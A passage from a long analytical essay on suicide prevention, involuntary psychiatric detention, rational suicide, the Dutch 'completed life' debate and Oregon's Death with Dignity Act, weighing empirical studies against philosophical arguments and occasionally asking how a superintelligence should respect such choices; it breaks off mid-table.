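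His point about rare deaths is better. The estimate comes from small differences in an uncommon outcome, and one county's data can't make it precise. The method also assumes that a strict doctor affects patients only by detaining them. If strict doctors are also brusquer, or make worse referrals when they release someone, the estimate would include some harm that detention didn't cause. The researchers can't test that directly, although it helps that other doctors treat the patient on the ward.

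Case Western Reserve University's *Medicine's Awais Aftab weighs in on study linking involuntary psychiatric hospitalization* reports that Aftab, a psychiatrist, was sceptical at first but found the data compelling. He isn't completely independent, since he helped the study's researchers understand the system. He advises admitting patients only "if you're very sure this is what they need", and blames unnecessary admissions partly on doctors' fear of liability. Doctors may be sued if a patient dies after they release them, but few people ever find out when a detention was unnecessary.

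### Which patients hospital may help

A much larger American study suggests that hospital admission does help some suicidal patients, though it made no difference on average. Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, analysed 196,610 emergency or urgent-care visits by veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. After adjustment for what the medical records showed, 11.9% of those admitted attempted suicide within a year, compared with 12.0% of those not admitted.

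The association between admission and risk varied widely among patients. For those who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission was associated with a risk of another attempt that was 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on their diagnosis. For most of those who had only suicidal thoughts, or whose attempt was two to seven days old, there was no such difference. Ross and colleagues estimated that admission lowered the risk for 28% of patients and raised it for 24%. They calculated that a rule sending each patient wherever the model predicted they would do better might cut attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%.

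That pattern fits interviews with survivors, which suggest that suicidal intent passes quickly. A ward may protect someone in the worst hours of a crisis, but someone who reaches a doctor several days later may already be past the worst and would still face the disruption of a hospital stay. This difference in timing might also explain part of the Allegheny result. A "reported attempt" there could be up to 30 days old, so many of the judgment-call patients may have resembled the veterans who gained nothing from hospitalization.

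But the study didn't randomly assign these veterans to doctors, and a statistical model can adjust only for what the records contain. Ninety percent of the veterans were men, and their median age was 53. The study also covered psychiatric admission in general, not forced admission specifically. The figures for the past day are promising enough that applying the Allegheny result to everybody would be reckless, but they don't prove that compulsion works.

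The Danish study *Psychiatric Hospital Admission and Later Mental Health, Crime, and Labor Market Outcomes* also used an accident of timing: how full psychiatric hospitals had been in the weeks before a patient's first contact, since full hospitals admit fewer people. Admission substantially reduced both self-harm and crime in the short run, but led to more readmissions and weaker ties to work in the long run. These results differ from the American ones on danger but are roughly similar on jobs. The Danish patients included people who wanted to be in hospital, and Danish wards may also provide better care, or their staff may choose borderline patients differently.

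The most favourable recent evidence comes from Sweden. *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden* (Berge, Gerle and Lindström, 2026) compared suicide rates in 20 counties between 2015 and 2024, while psychiatric beds fell from about 31 to 24 per 100,000 people. Within a county, ten more beds per 100,000 were associated with 7.6% fewer suicides. If beds were the cause, restoring the 2015 level would prevent about 83 suicides a year. That is a big assumption, because a county that closes beds may also be cutting other services. It also measured available beds, not compulsory stays. The paper also cites a Hong Kong study that found no overall link between beds and suicide rates.

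Swedish records also show that the period after discharge is dangerous. Grossmann and colleagues followed 72,275 people who had received involuntary care, and 2.9% died by suicide over a median of 4.4 years. In the first month after discharge, their suicide rate was about 198 times that of the general population. That first-month rate was about the same as for psychiatric inpatients overall, but over five years the rate was 57% higher. We can't tell from these figures whether involuntary care prevented or caused deaths, because the patients were very ill before they were detained. Only 38 of the 2,104 suicides happened during a hospital stay, so any protection the ward gave mostly ended at discharge.

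### Why suicide is so hard to predict

Any doctor who detains a patient to prevent a suicide is making a prediction. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues reviewed fifty years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Matthew Spittal and colleagues concluded in a 2025 review that machine learning algorithms did no better than older risk scales and classed many people who later harmed themselves or died as low risk.

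Suicide is hard to predict partly because it is rare, even among psychiatric patients. Suppose a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 10,000 patients, 50 of whom will die by suicide. Sensitivity is the share of future suicides that the test catches, so it flags 40 of the 50. Specificity is the share of the other patients that it correctly clears, so it also flags 10% of the other 9,950, or 995 people. Only 3.9% of the 1,035 people flagged will die by suicide. These numbers are invented, but the test is much better than chance.

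The next table shows what happens when the test improves.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged | Future suicides among them | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 90% | 1,035 | 40 | 3.9% |
| 99% | 90% | about 1,045 | about 50 | 4.7% |
| 80% | 99.9% | about 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 99% | 99.9% | about 60 | about 50 | 83% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from specificity, which is how reliably the system clears healthy people. Higher specificity greatly increases how often a flag is right, while catching the last ten deaths hardly changes it. A future system that could predict that well would therefore remove some of the present uncertainty.

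Even a system that watched everyone would mostly flag people who would not die by suicide. At the global rate, about 9 of 100,000 randomly chosen people would die by suicide in a year. The best test in the table would flag nearly all of them, along with 100 others. About eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong, even though the test would classify about 99.9% of people correctly.

Even with an accurate prediction, the doctor also has to judge whether detention would help and whether the patient's wish to die is settled. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* points out that the patients at highest risk aren't necessarily the ones whom existing treatment helps most. A woman who has wanted to die for ten years and has put her affairs in order might be easier to predict than a man who will act on impulse, but soft paternalism gives much less reason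 to stop her.

### Cholbi's three conditions

The philosopher Michael Cholbi has turned these problems into an argument against routine coercion. In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), he describes a "Paternalistic Presumption" that he thinks is common among clinicians. According to this presumption, when someone shows signs of being suicidal, the burden of proof falls on whoever would hold back. Cholbi grants for the sake of argument that paternalism can be justified, so this is a different objection from his Kantian one or from the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's rejection of all psychiatric coercion. He sets three conditions:

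1. The person is in fact likely to die by suicide unless someone steps in.
2. The measure works, and works better than one the person would agree to.
3. The person's life as a whole goes better as a result.

Cholbi quotes a researcher who compares experts' predictions of suicidal thoughts to a coin flip. His evidence on whether the measures work is Fox and colleagues' review of more than 1,100 randomised trials, in which the most common treatments did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths. He adds that people who cooperate with help tend to benefit more from it. A measure can meet the second condition and still fail the third, because it may lengthen someone's life but make it worse, for instance if she loses her career and her trust in other people as a result.

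The Allegheny results support him on the last two conditions, at least for borderline cases. A 2020 study by Jordan and McNiel, which Emanuel and colleagues cite, also supports him. It found that patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after leaving. This is weaker evidence than the natural experiment, because those patients may have been more distressed to begin with.

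Clinicians can reply that people will die if doctors wait for certainty, and that death, unlike detention, can't be reversed. In the invented example, a doctor who relied on the first test and required better-than-even odds of suicide would detain nobody, and all 50 patients would die. We don't usually demand such odds before preventing a death. People insist on smoke alarms, for example, although very few houses burn down.

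This is a good reply to Cholbi's first condition if "likely" means more likely than not. A 3.9% risk is more than enough to justify a long conversation or a phone call the next morning. How high the risk needs to be depends on how much the measure burdens the person, and sending the police to someone's house burdens them more than a smoke alarm does.

The reply is much weaker if detention is dangerous. Suppose doctors detained all 1,035 flagged patients and this prevented ten of the 40 deaths. If detention also raised the risk of death for the other 995 by one percentage point, as it seems to have done for Allegheny patients whose cases were judgment calls, it would kill about ten others. The harm might be far smaller outside that group, and the benefit larger for people who have just made an attempt. But a doctor can't assume that detention is the cautious choice just because she can reverse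 it. For now the evidence favours holding people briefly in the first day after an attempt, and sending most borderline patients home with real support.

The first two conditions depend heavily on the state of medicine. The first would be met more often if prediction improved, and the second if treatment improved. The third depends partly on what makes this particular person's life good, which neither a perfect forecast nor a cure for depression would fully settle.

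### Whether patients later say thank you

Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, proposed in 1975 that commitment should depend on treatable illness rather than danger. He wanted doctors to commit a patient only when they could reliably diagnose a severe illness, the patient was suffering badly, an effective treatment was available, the illness had impaired her ability to decide about the treatment, and a reasonable person would accept it. Stone expected a patient who met these conditions to be grateful afterwards, so people call this the "thank you" theory. It relies on retrospective endorsement, but it is also a form of soft paternalism because it requires that the patient's capacity to decide be impaired.

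Many of Allegheny's borderline detentions look hard to defend by that standard. Stone required effective treatment, but detention seems to have raised this group's risk of death without increasing their outpatient care or improving their use of medication.

Researchers have since asked patients whether they later felt grateful. William Gardner and colleagues reported in 1999 that many American patients who had denied needing hospital when they arrived said some weeks after discharge that they had needed it. But they still felt coerced and didn't seem grateful for the experience. Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed involuntary patients in England for a year and reported in 2009 that fewer than half of those they interviewed thought their admission had been justified.

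Many patients later approve of having been detained, but not enough for a doctor to assume that a particular patient will. The true share may be lower than the interviews suggest, because patients who are angry at psychiatry have less reason to talk to researchers a year later, and those who have died can't be interviewed. The surveys also covered psychiatric patients in general, and people detained after a suicide attempt may feel differently from people detained during a psychotic episode. The treatment itself can be part of the reason a patient answers favourably.

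The same person can also give different answers to "Did you need to be in hospital?", "Was it right to force you?" and "Are you glad to be alive?" Emanuel and colleagues heard many stories of patients who, after a bad stay, cut ties with the relative who had made the call. Some of those patients may be very glad they didn't die and still think the relative should have come over and sat with them instead.

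## The Brongersma case and the arguments over rational suicide

In 1998 Philip Sutorius, a Dutch family doctor, helped his patient Edward Brongersma, an 86-year-old former senator, to die and reported it to the authorities. Brongersma had no serious illness. He suffered from incontinence, dizziness and immobility and said he was tired of life, according to katolsk.no (2001), a Norwegian Catholic site that relayed a Reuters report. He had discussed his wish to die with Sutorius as many as nine times. Doctors who detain a suicidal patient usually suspect that an illness or a crisis lies behind the wish to die, but Sutorius had little reason to suspect either.

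The prosecution used the case to establish the limits of Dutch law. Three medical experts concluded that Brongersma had suffered unbearably and that no medical treatment was possible, and the first court accepted that Sutorius had made a justifiable choice. In December 2001 an appeal court found Sutorius guilty of assisting a suicide but didn't jail him. The appeal judges accepted that Brongersma's problems weren't medical and that family doctors have no special expertise in such problems. They also believed that Sutorius had promised to help too soon and should have looked for other answers to Brongersma's sense that his life was pointless.

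The Supreme Court settled the matter in 2002. Doctors may help only patients with a medically classifiable physical or psychiatric disorder, as Sheldon, in *Being “tired of life” is not grounds for euthanasia*, reported, and that disorder must be the main source of the suffering. (Germany's constitutional court later took the opposite view, that the right to a self-chosen death doesn't depend on illness.)

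The Dutch judges decided what a doctor may do. They did not decide that Brongersma's wish was irrational, or that somebody should have stopped him. Part of their reasoning was that doctors are experts on disease, not on whether a life is worth living. A superintelligence would probably know a great deal about both, so it could not rely on that reason.

### From the ruling to the completed-life bill

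In 1991, before the Brongersma case, the Dutch Supreme Court judge Huib Drion proposed that older people who were tired of life should be able to end it without involving a doctor. *Divergent Views and Experiences Regarding ‘Completed Life’ and Euthanasia in the Netherlands* (Satalkar and van der Geest, 2021) traces what followed. In 2010, 116,871 people signed a petition to allow assisted dying for anyone aged 70 or over with a consistent and well-considered wish to die. The government appointed a committee, which in January 2016 advised against changing the law. Its members thought that very few people in fairly good health want to die, and that a new law might put pressure on old people. Nine months later two ministers proposed a new law anyway, and the liberal party D66 drafted one.

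Doctors were divided too. The Royal Dutch Medical Association welcomed the Supreme Court's ruling for its clarity, but in 2004 it published a report arguing that the court had defined the scope of medicine too narrowly. Jos Dijkhuis, the psychologist who led that inquiry, said the doctors had found no classifiable disease in more than half of the cases his committee considered. Still, while 85% of Dutch doctors could imagine helping a cancer patient die, only 27% could imagine doing so for a patient who was tired of life.

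The D66 bill would allow an "end-of-life counsellor", who need not be a doctor, to help people die if they are 75 or over and not seriously ill. Existing law requires a doctor to be satisfied that the request is voluntary and that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. Under the bill, the decision would ultimately depend on the older person's own wish.

The first version gave the counsellor two months to assess that wish. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch parliament on legislation, thought this too short to ensure that the wish was "stable and coherent", according to DutchNews.nl (2023). D66 raised the period to six months and gave doctors a legal role. The party kept the phrase "completed life", although the Council found it too positive and preferred to speak of suffering from life.

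Political parties questioned the bill's sponsor, the D66 member Anne-Marijke Podt, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2025), a committee report of the Dutch lower house. The liberal VVD asked why a life that has lost all its value doesn't already count as unbearable suffering. The Socialist Party asked how anyone could distinguish people who would want to die in any society from people who want to die because they are poor, lonely or badly cared for. The second question is probably the hardest for the bill, because six months of interviews would show how long someone had wanted to die but not whether a decent care home would have changed their mind.

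In December 2025 the bill's sponsor had still not replied in writing, according to *Overzicht van wetgeving en beleid op het terrein van medische ethiek* (2025), an official list of pending legislation. In September 2026 the lower house agreed to consider a separate citizens' initiative for more say over one's own death, which had nearly 76,000 signatures. Omroep Brabant's *Euthanasie-initiatief van Wim van Dijk (81) komt in de Tweede Kamer* (2026) describes it as the latest step in an 81-year-old campaigner's long fight for looser rules.

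Some people in Brongersma's position may already qualify without a new law. In questions recorded by the Tweede Kamer (2025), MPs cited an annual report that included 397 cases of euthanasia for an accumulation of conditions of old age. *No (true) right to die* (van den Ende and Asscher, 2024) explains that such patients still need medically classifiable disorders. But incontinence and dizziness often have a cause that a doctor can name, so an 86-year-old with Brongersma's complaints might well get a different answer today. *Is Assisted Dying Really a Matter for Medical Regulation?* warns that helping people who are tired of life turns an ordinary feeling into a medical problem. The Supreme Court's rule was meant to prevent this, but it also gives people who are tired of life a reason to present themselves as ill.

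### Older people who want to die without severe illness

The Dutch government commissioned a study to find out how many people the bill might affect. Els van Wijngaarden and colleagues presented it in January 2020. More than 21,000 people over 55 filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers also interviewed dozens of older people, analysed more than 200 requests for euthanasia and surveyed 1,600 family doctors. They estimated that 0.18% of people aged 55 and over, or just over 10,000 people nationwide, are not seriously ill but wish to end their lives. More than a third of this group wanted somebody to help them do so.

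If the researchers didn't weight the answers heavily, the 0.18% represents about 38 people in the sample of 21,000, and chance alone could put the national total anywhere between roughly 7,000 and 14,000. The finding that over a third wanted help would come from as few as 13 respondents. The study is fairly reliable evidence that the wish is rare, but much weaker evidence of what the people who have it want.

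The researchers thought "completed life" was a misleading name for what they found. The wish to die often came with emotional suffering, loneliness, poverty or a fear of becoming dependent. They described it as complex, ambivalent and tied to circumstances, which suggests that for many people it was not settled.

Van Wijngaarden had seen the same ambivalence in 2013, when she and her colleagues interviewed 25 people aged 67 to 99 who felt that their lives were complete. All were mentally competent, and none showed signs of a serious physical or mental illness. They seemed determined to die but kept postponing it. They described their wish as reasoned but also said it drove them, and they felt both detached from life and attached to it. The researchers had recruited them through magazine advertisements for older people who wished to die, which might be expected to attract people with unusually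 firm wishes. Interviews like these can't measure how often such a wish goes away, but they make it hard to assume that an articulate, competent person of 82 has made a final decision.

### Hume, Brandt and the years ahead

Philosophers call a suicide rational if the person's own values and a sound view of their prospects support it. The Supreme Court's medical test does not establish whether either requirement is met. A person with no illness may judge her future more accurately than a person with cancer does.

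David Hume wrote the classic defence of suicide in an essay published after his death. Christian writers had argued that suicide disturbs the order God gave the world. Hume replied that people also disturb that order whenever they treat a disease, and nobody objects to that. He also thought that people have no duty to suffer greatly for a small benefit to society, and that sickness, old age and misfortune can make a life worse than no life at all.

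Hume saw that people might act on a whim, but he trusted the natural fear of death to stop them. The survivors in Houston and Innsbruck, many of whom acted within minutes, are strong evidence against this. His view fits Brongersma much better. But Hume also thought that the death of someone who burdens others could be "laudable", which is a dangerous idea to apply to the old. Two of the men van Wijngaarden interviewed, aged 83 and 92, felt they were in their families' way, and they may have been wrong.

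Richard Brandt turned Hume's general claim into a test. Someone who is thinking about suicide, he argued, is choosing between possible futures, one of which ends soon while the others end later. The rational choice is the one she would make if she used all the available information well and took all her desires into account, including those she would have later. Take an invented example. Hanna is a retired teacher of 82 who has outlived her husband and can no longer see well enough to read. She tells her doctor that she has had enough. The test would go like this:

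1. **List the futures.** Hanna has compared dying soon with six more years alone in her flat. She has left out a third possibility, which is to move to a building where an old colleague lives and where someone would teach her to use audiobooks.
2. **Get the facts.** She thinks there is a 10% chance that she would like living there. Her doctor knows that about 60% of people in her situation do.
3. **Count later wishes.** At present she doesn't want to meet anyone. A year from now she may care a lot about a new friend, and Brandt would give that wish the same standing as today's.
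4. **Judge calmly.** If she is depressed or has just had a terrible week, she should get treatment or wait before relying on her own estimate.
5. **Compare whole lives.** She then asks which future she would prefer, all things considered.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the second step. If each good year counts as +1, each bad year as −1, and the absence of further years as 0, then moving is worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.8 on Hanna's own estimate. On her doctor's estimate, it is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = +1.2. Both sums use Hanna's values and differ only in the forecast.

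Even those sums understate the case for moving, because Hanna doesn't have to commit to six years. She can try the new place for a year and then reconsider. She then risks one bad year for the chance of six good ones, so the move is worth trying if its chance of success is better than one in seven. Brandt didn't put numbers on lives, and nobody could score Hanna's this precisely, but the last calculation shows why it is usually sensible to try something before giving up on everything.

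Other philosophers have proposed similar conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Battin requires that the person can reason about causes, sees the world realistically and has enough information, and that dying would spare them future harm and fit their deepest commitments. Under conditions like these, Brongersma's case is less clear than either side in court made it seem. He had thought about his decision for a long time, and the experts found no treatment for him. But when the appeal court objected that Sutorius agreed too soon, it was in effect objecting that nobody had finished Brandt's first two steps.

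#### Whether death can be compared with life

Some philosophers think no such test can work. Philip Devine argued that a rational choice of death would require knowing what being dead is like, which nobody knows. Christopher Cowley argued that people reason about what to do with a future in mind, and suicide removes that future.

Brandt avoids both problems by comparing two lives of different lengths, which requires no judgment about the state of being dead. When we say a rescued swimmer is better off, we mean that her longer life will be better than the shorter one would have been. If more years can make a life better, they can in principle also make it worse, so the idea of rational suicide is not a contradiction. The comparison is still difficult because we can only predict what the longer life would be like.

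#### Whether depression ruins the forecast

Depression distorts that forecast more than anything else, as Brandt accepted. Cholbi's *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention* cites estimates that 70% to 95% of suicidal people have a mental illness. If Hanna is depressed, her figure of 10% may be a symptom of her depression.

The best answer on Brandt's behalf is that others can often check a forecast. Hanna's doctor can show her the figures, arrange a visit and introduce her to people who have moved. If she then becomes interested, her wish to die came from a mistake about the future. If she can't take in the figures, or agrees with them and five minutes later says that nothing will ever help, depression is probably distorting her judgment and treatment should come first. But she might accept the 60% and still not want that life, in which case a better forecast won't settle the question.

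A superintelligence could carry out most of Brandt's steps far better than any doctor. It would know of options that Hanna had never heard of and could predict how she would feel in each. But Brandt's test counts her future wishes, and he never had to consider a system with enough power over her mind to determine them. If the system could make her content in any circumstances, the test would always favour living, whatever she cares about now. To keep the test meaningful, the system would have to exclude any wishes it had planted.

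### Sovereignty and coercion

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, based his argument on a person's authority over their own life, not on the rationality of their choices. In *Harm to Self* (1986) he compared a competent adult to a sovereign state. Just as other countries may not take over a badly governed state merely because they could run it better, other people may not take over someone's life merely because they would make wiser choices. His view is still a demanding kind of soft paternalism. It allows interference when a choice might not be voluntary, and it requires stronger evidence that the choice is voluntary the more serious and irreversible the harm.

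Superior knowledge hardly affects this argument. A state gains no right to rule its neighbour by becoming much better at economics. So under Feinberg's view, unlike Brandt's, a superintelligence should not override the decision of someone who has really made up their mind, however good its forecasts become.

The Dutch dispute shows two weaknesses in the argument from sovereignty. Sovereignty gives a person only a right to non-interference, but Brongersma wanted help. It also fits badly with the age limit in the D66 bill. If the bill rests on self-determination, it is hard to see why a person would gain this authority at 75. If the age limit is there because old people have less to lose, the bill depends on a judgment about the value of their lives, which Feinberg wanted to keep out of the law.

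The interviews also raise the problem of a wish that changes from day to day. If a man says on Monday that he is ready to die, and on Tuesday finds a reason to put it off, respect for his sovereignty doesn't determine which day's decision is his. The natural answer is to wait until he stops changing his mind, but then the case for respecting his choice depends mostly on the evidence that his wish is settled.

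Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who rejected all psychiatric coercion, would not have made him wait. He thought forcible suicide prevention treats a legitimate use of freedom as a disease. His position has some merit. The borderline patients in Allegheny County were apparently more likely to die after doctors detained them, and people who expect to be locked up for mentioning suicide have a good reason not to mention it.

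But Szasz's rule doesn't distinguish between Brongersma, who raised the subject repeatedly with his doctor, and a teenager who decided five minutes ago. Holding the teenager back for an hour deprives her of very little, and most people who survive a crisis do not go on to die by suicide. A ban on force would also do little to limit a superintelligence that could talk anyone into anything, since it would never need to use force.

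### Dignity and the harm of an option

Immanuel Kant thought that suicide was wrong even when it harmed nobody else. He argued that a person's rational will is the source of all her duties, so if she kills herself to escape an unpleasant condition, she treats that will as a mere tool for her own comfort. On this view, Brongersma's age, his health and the stability of his wish are irrelevant, because the wrong lies in the kind of reason he acted on.

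One reply is that respect for rational agency can sometimes support suicide. Someone who knows that an illness will soon destroy her ability to think might refuse to live through that loss because she values the ability. This reply doesn't help Brongersma's case much, since being tired of life doesn't threaten a person's reason. A broader reply is that Kant's argument, even if it works, shows only that the person is acting wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates whether suicide is wrong from whether others should prevent it, and people are generally free to do many things that wrong only themselves. A superintelligence that accepted Kant's argument would still need another reason to use force.

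In a 1999 essay, the American philosopher David Velleman defended a version of Kant's view. He argued that we care about what is good for people because we think the people themselves matter, so it would be a mistake to end a person's life just to gain something good for that person or to avoid something bad. Velleman allowed an exception when pain or illness is destroying someone's capacity to function as a rational person. The exception would not have covered Brongersma, who could discuss his situation lucidly.

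Critics can accept that persons have this special worth and still ask what respecting it requires. If Hanna matters because she can reason about her own life, her reasoning should count for something even when others dislike her conclusion. Velleman's argument might well persuade her to see her life differently, but it is much less convincing as a reason to overrule her, because others would then be using her own dignity to justify ignoring what she thinks.

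Velleman's other argument, from 1992, is about what an offer does to the person who receives it, and it doesn't depend on Kant. Until someone offers an old woman the option of dying, she is alive without having chosen to be, and nobody expects her to explain why. Once she has the option, staying alive becomes her choice, and she or her family may start to wonder whether she can justify it. The offer can leave her worse off even if nobody pressures her and she never accepts it.

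Dutch critics have similar worries about the bill. Its sponsor wrote of very old people that everything of value lies behind them, and MPs of the farmers' party BBB asked whether she shared that judgment. The medical association called it very undesirable to send old people such a signal while their care is under strain. Counting the people who use a law wouldn't reveal this harm, because it would also affect people who never apply.

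The best reply is that withholding the option harms people too. Satalkar and van der Geest describe interviews with nine signatories of the 2010 petition, aged 48 to 70, who feared a miserable and dehumanising end and wanted the comfort of knowing that they could avoid it. Both effects are probably real, and much depends on how the option comes up. A law that singles out everyone over 75 sends all of them a message that a doctor does not send by listening when a patient raises the subject. A superintelligence that talked to millions of old people every day should never bring it up first.

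### Cholbi's defence of rational agency

Michael Cholbi, whose empirical doubts about coercion are discussed in the previous section, has also worked out when intervention would be justified in principle. He calls his view Kantian paternalism, though he doesn't claim that Kant held it. On this view, others may interfere with a person only to protect her pursuit of her own rationally chosen ends, and never to replace those ends with better ones, even if her idea of a good life is counting blades of grass.

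Cholbi distinguishes two reasons people fail to pursue their ends well. A person makes a mistake when she has the information she needs and a sound mind but still chooses badly. Her reasoning is distorted when a disorder or similar defect corrupts her beliefs or her ability to weigh them. Cholbi holds that only distortion justifies interference. Others may hold Hanna back for a while if depression has convinced her that she would hate the new building, but they may only argue with her if she is well and has been careless with the evidence.

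It seems strange to protect one woman and not the other when both would lose the same good years. Cholbi answers that ordinary mistakes are so common that letting others correct them would leave people with almost no choices of their own. This answer becomes more important as the paternalist becomes more capable, because a superintelligence would notice errors in nearly every decision, and a rule that let it correct them all would put it in charge of almost everything people decide.

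Cholbi also insists that interference must be justifiable to the person as she is now. It isn't enough that she would thank her rescuers later, or that she held different values last year. Under this requirement, a system could not justify intervening by citing gratitude that it had itself induced.

He accepts intervention as a default that evidence can overturn, because so many suicidal people reason under some distortion and death would destroy whatever they care about. But he would not require a terminal illness, or a motive that other people understand, before others must refrain from interfering. If someone with a treatable condition prefers death to treatment and her reasoning is sound, he thinks it would be wrong to stop her. He disagrees with the Dutch Supreme Court on this point, although the court was ruling on assistance and he is writing about interference.

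The view does not cover people who no longer have any ends. In 1793 Maria von Herbert wrote to Kant that she felt a vast emptiness and that nothing attracted her. Cholbi calls her state suicidal nihilism. A pessimist still wants things but believes she can't have them, so others can act on behalf of what she wants. Cholbi concludes that a suicidal nihilist has no ends for a Kantian paternalist to protect. Others could keep her alive only for a different kind of reason, such as a moral duty she has or their own wish that she live. He finds this puzzling, because the people the view leaves out may be among those who would benefit most from being stopped.

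But this emptiness is often a symptom of depression, and people who recover start to want things again. Cholbi can't appeal to those later wants, since he has ruled out acting for the sake of a future self. This looks like a good reason to relax that rule, at least where the emptiness is recent and treatment is likely to lift it. Even if the rule stands, rescuers have a case for delay, because nobody can reliably tell a nihilist from a pessimist in the middle of a crisis.

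Many of the older people in the Dutch interviews sound more like pessimists. They spoke of aching loneliness and the pain of no longer mattering to anyone, and a person who feels that pain still wants to matter. Company, useful work or a family that asked for their advice might give some of them what they want, and offering these things wouldn't override their choices.

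## Oregon's law for people with six months to live

Edward Brongersma could not have got help to die in Oregon, because he was tired of life but not dying. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, covers only people whom doctors expect to die within six months. Under the Act, whether a person's situation is bad enough to allow help to die depends mainly on how soon they will die anyway.

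### How a patient qualifies

*Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*, published by the Oregon Health Authority, requires a patient to be at least 18 and able to make and communicate decisions about her health care. She must also have an incurable and irreversible disease that will, "within reasonable medical judgment", cause death within six months. Nobody qualifies because of age or disability alone.

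Take an invented patient, Ruth, who is 76 and has advanced cancer. The procedure would go like this:

1. Ruth asks her doctor for the medication. The doctor checks her diagnosis, her capacity and whether she is acting freely, and tells her about the alternatives, including hospice care and pain control.
2. A second doctor examines her and her records and confirms all this in writing.
3. If either doctor suspects that depression or another disorder is impairing her judgment, that doctor must refer her to a psychiatrist or psychologist. Nobody may write the prescription until the specialist has ruled this out.
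4. She signs a written request in front of two witnesses. At least one of them must not be a relative, an heir or an employee of the place where she is receiving care.
5. At least 15 days after her first request she asks again, and her doctor must offer her the chance to withdraw.
6. Her doctor may then write the prescription, as long as 48 hours have passed since the written request. Ruth decides whether and when to use it, and she has to take it herself.

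Ruth needs capacity to make the request, but she can withdraw it at any time, whatever her mental state. This difference makes sense if wrongly helping someone die is worse than wrongly making them wait.

The checks stop once she has the prescription. No doctor has to be there when she takes the medication, or ask her whether she still wants to take it. One person who died in 2025 had first asked for the medication almost seven years earlier. Oregon's deputy state health officer told Irish legislators that the law adds no medical oversight beyond what applies to other care (Jeanne (2023), in *Opening statement*).

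Legislators have since relaxed two of the conditions. Since 2020, doctors have been able to skip the waiting periods for patients likely to die before those periods end. In 2023 the state dropped the requirement that patients live in Oregon, which appears in Justia's *2011 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2011). Prescriptions rose by about 29% that year, and Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026) attributes most of the increase to the end of the residency requirement. That seems doubtful, since only 24 of the 609 people who received prescriptions in 2024 lived outside the state.

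### Who used the law in 2025

Doctors wrote prescriptions for 637 people in 2025, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). This is what the agency knew about them by late January 2026:

| Outcome | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the medication and died | 358 | 56% |
| Died without taking it | 100 | 16% |
| Died, but the agency doesn't know whether they took it | 80 | 13% |
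| No information on death or use | 99 | 16% |

Another 42 people died in 2025 using prescriptions from earlier years. That brought the year's deaths under the law to 400, or about 1% of all deaths in Oregon.

The most common concerns on the reporting forms were losing autonomy and being less able to do the things that made life enjoyable, each recorded for 89% of those who died. Next came losing dignity at 65%, losing control of bodily functions at 53%, and being a burden on others at 40%. Pain, or worry about future pain, was recorded for only 37%, and the cost of treatment for 6%. Many people with long-term disabilities also depend on others for daily care, which is one reason disability activists object to the law.

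Doctors had referred only two of the 400 people for a psychiatric evaluation. The figure for all years is under 3%. These numbers leave out anyone a psychiatrist judged unfit to decide, because that person would never have received a prescription. But if doctors often referred patients and most passed, the number would be much higher than two. Either very few people with impaired judgment ask for the medication, or doctors rarely suspect a problem.

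Doctors also have little time to notice one. Patients who died in 2025 had known the prescribing doctor for a median of four weeks, compared with nine weeks for deaths up to 2023. Some had presumably changed doctors because their own had refused to write the prescription, which the law allows doctors to do. Nearly a third of the people who received prescriptions in 2025 didn't have to complete the waiting periods.

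### How much a six-month prognosis tells

Of the 400 people who died, 24 had lived for more than six months after getting their prescription, so doctors' forecasts were wrong in at least 6% of cases. The real share could be considerably higher, because someone who takes the medication in the second month might otherwise have been alive in the eighth.

A prognosis can also depend on which treatments the patient accepts. A man whose kidneys have failed might have weeks to live without dialysis and years with it. The statute requires his disease to be incurable, but its definition doesn't specify whether he must accept life-prolonging treatment. If he doesn't have to, he can meet the six-month limit by refusing dialysis.

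### Why some people never take the medication

At least 16% of the people who got prescriptions in 2025 never took the medication. The share could be as high as 44% if nobody with an unknown outcome took it. Supporters and critics of the law can both use this figure, because it has at least three possible explanations:

- **A changed mind.** Some people may have decided that they wanted whatever time they had left.
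- **Reassurance.** Others may have wanted only to know that they could end their lives if things became unbearable, and things never did.
- **Death from the illness.** Some may have meant to take it but died or became too weak first.

The third explanation probably accounts for many cases. Patients tend to ask late, and half of those who took the medication died within 24 days of their first request. Many others must have been too close to death to take it.

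The evidence for reassurance is mostly personal. In *UK End of Life Bill* (2026), Michael Nugent, who has campaigned for assisted dying for fifteen years, writes that his wife Anne made plans while dying of cancer in case she wanted to die sooner. He recalls that her quality of life then "soared", and she died naturally. We can't tell from one campaigner's memory how common this is, and a reliable promise of good pain relief might comfort some people just as much. If reassurance is common, the law helps people who never use it, though Velleman worried that merely having the option could harm them.

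An unused prescription therefore doesn't show that the patient's wish to die was unstable. To find out, somebody would have to ask patients regularly, between the prescription and their death, whether they still want to die.

### How the will to live changes near death

*Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999) describes a similar study of dying cancer patients in a Winnipeg palliative care unit, who had not necessarily asked for help to die. Of 585 people admitted, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to. Twice a day, each of them marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line.

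The typical change was less than 10 millimetres, whether the two ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. The largest changes were much bigger:

| Time between two ratings | Average of each patient's largest change |
| --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 33 mm |
| 24 hours | 36 mm |
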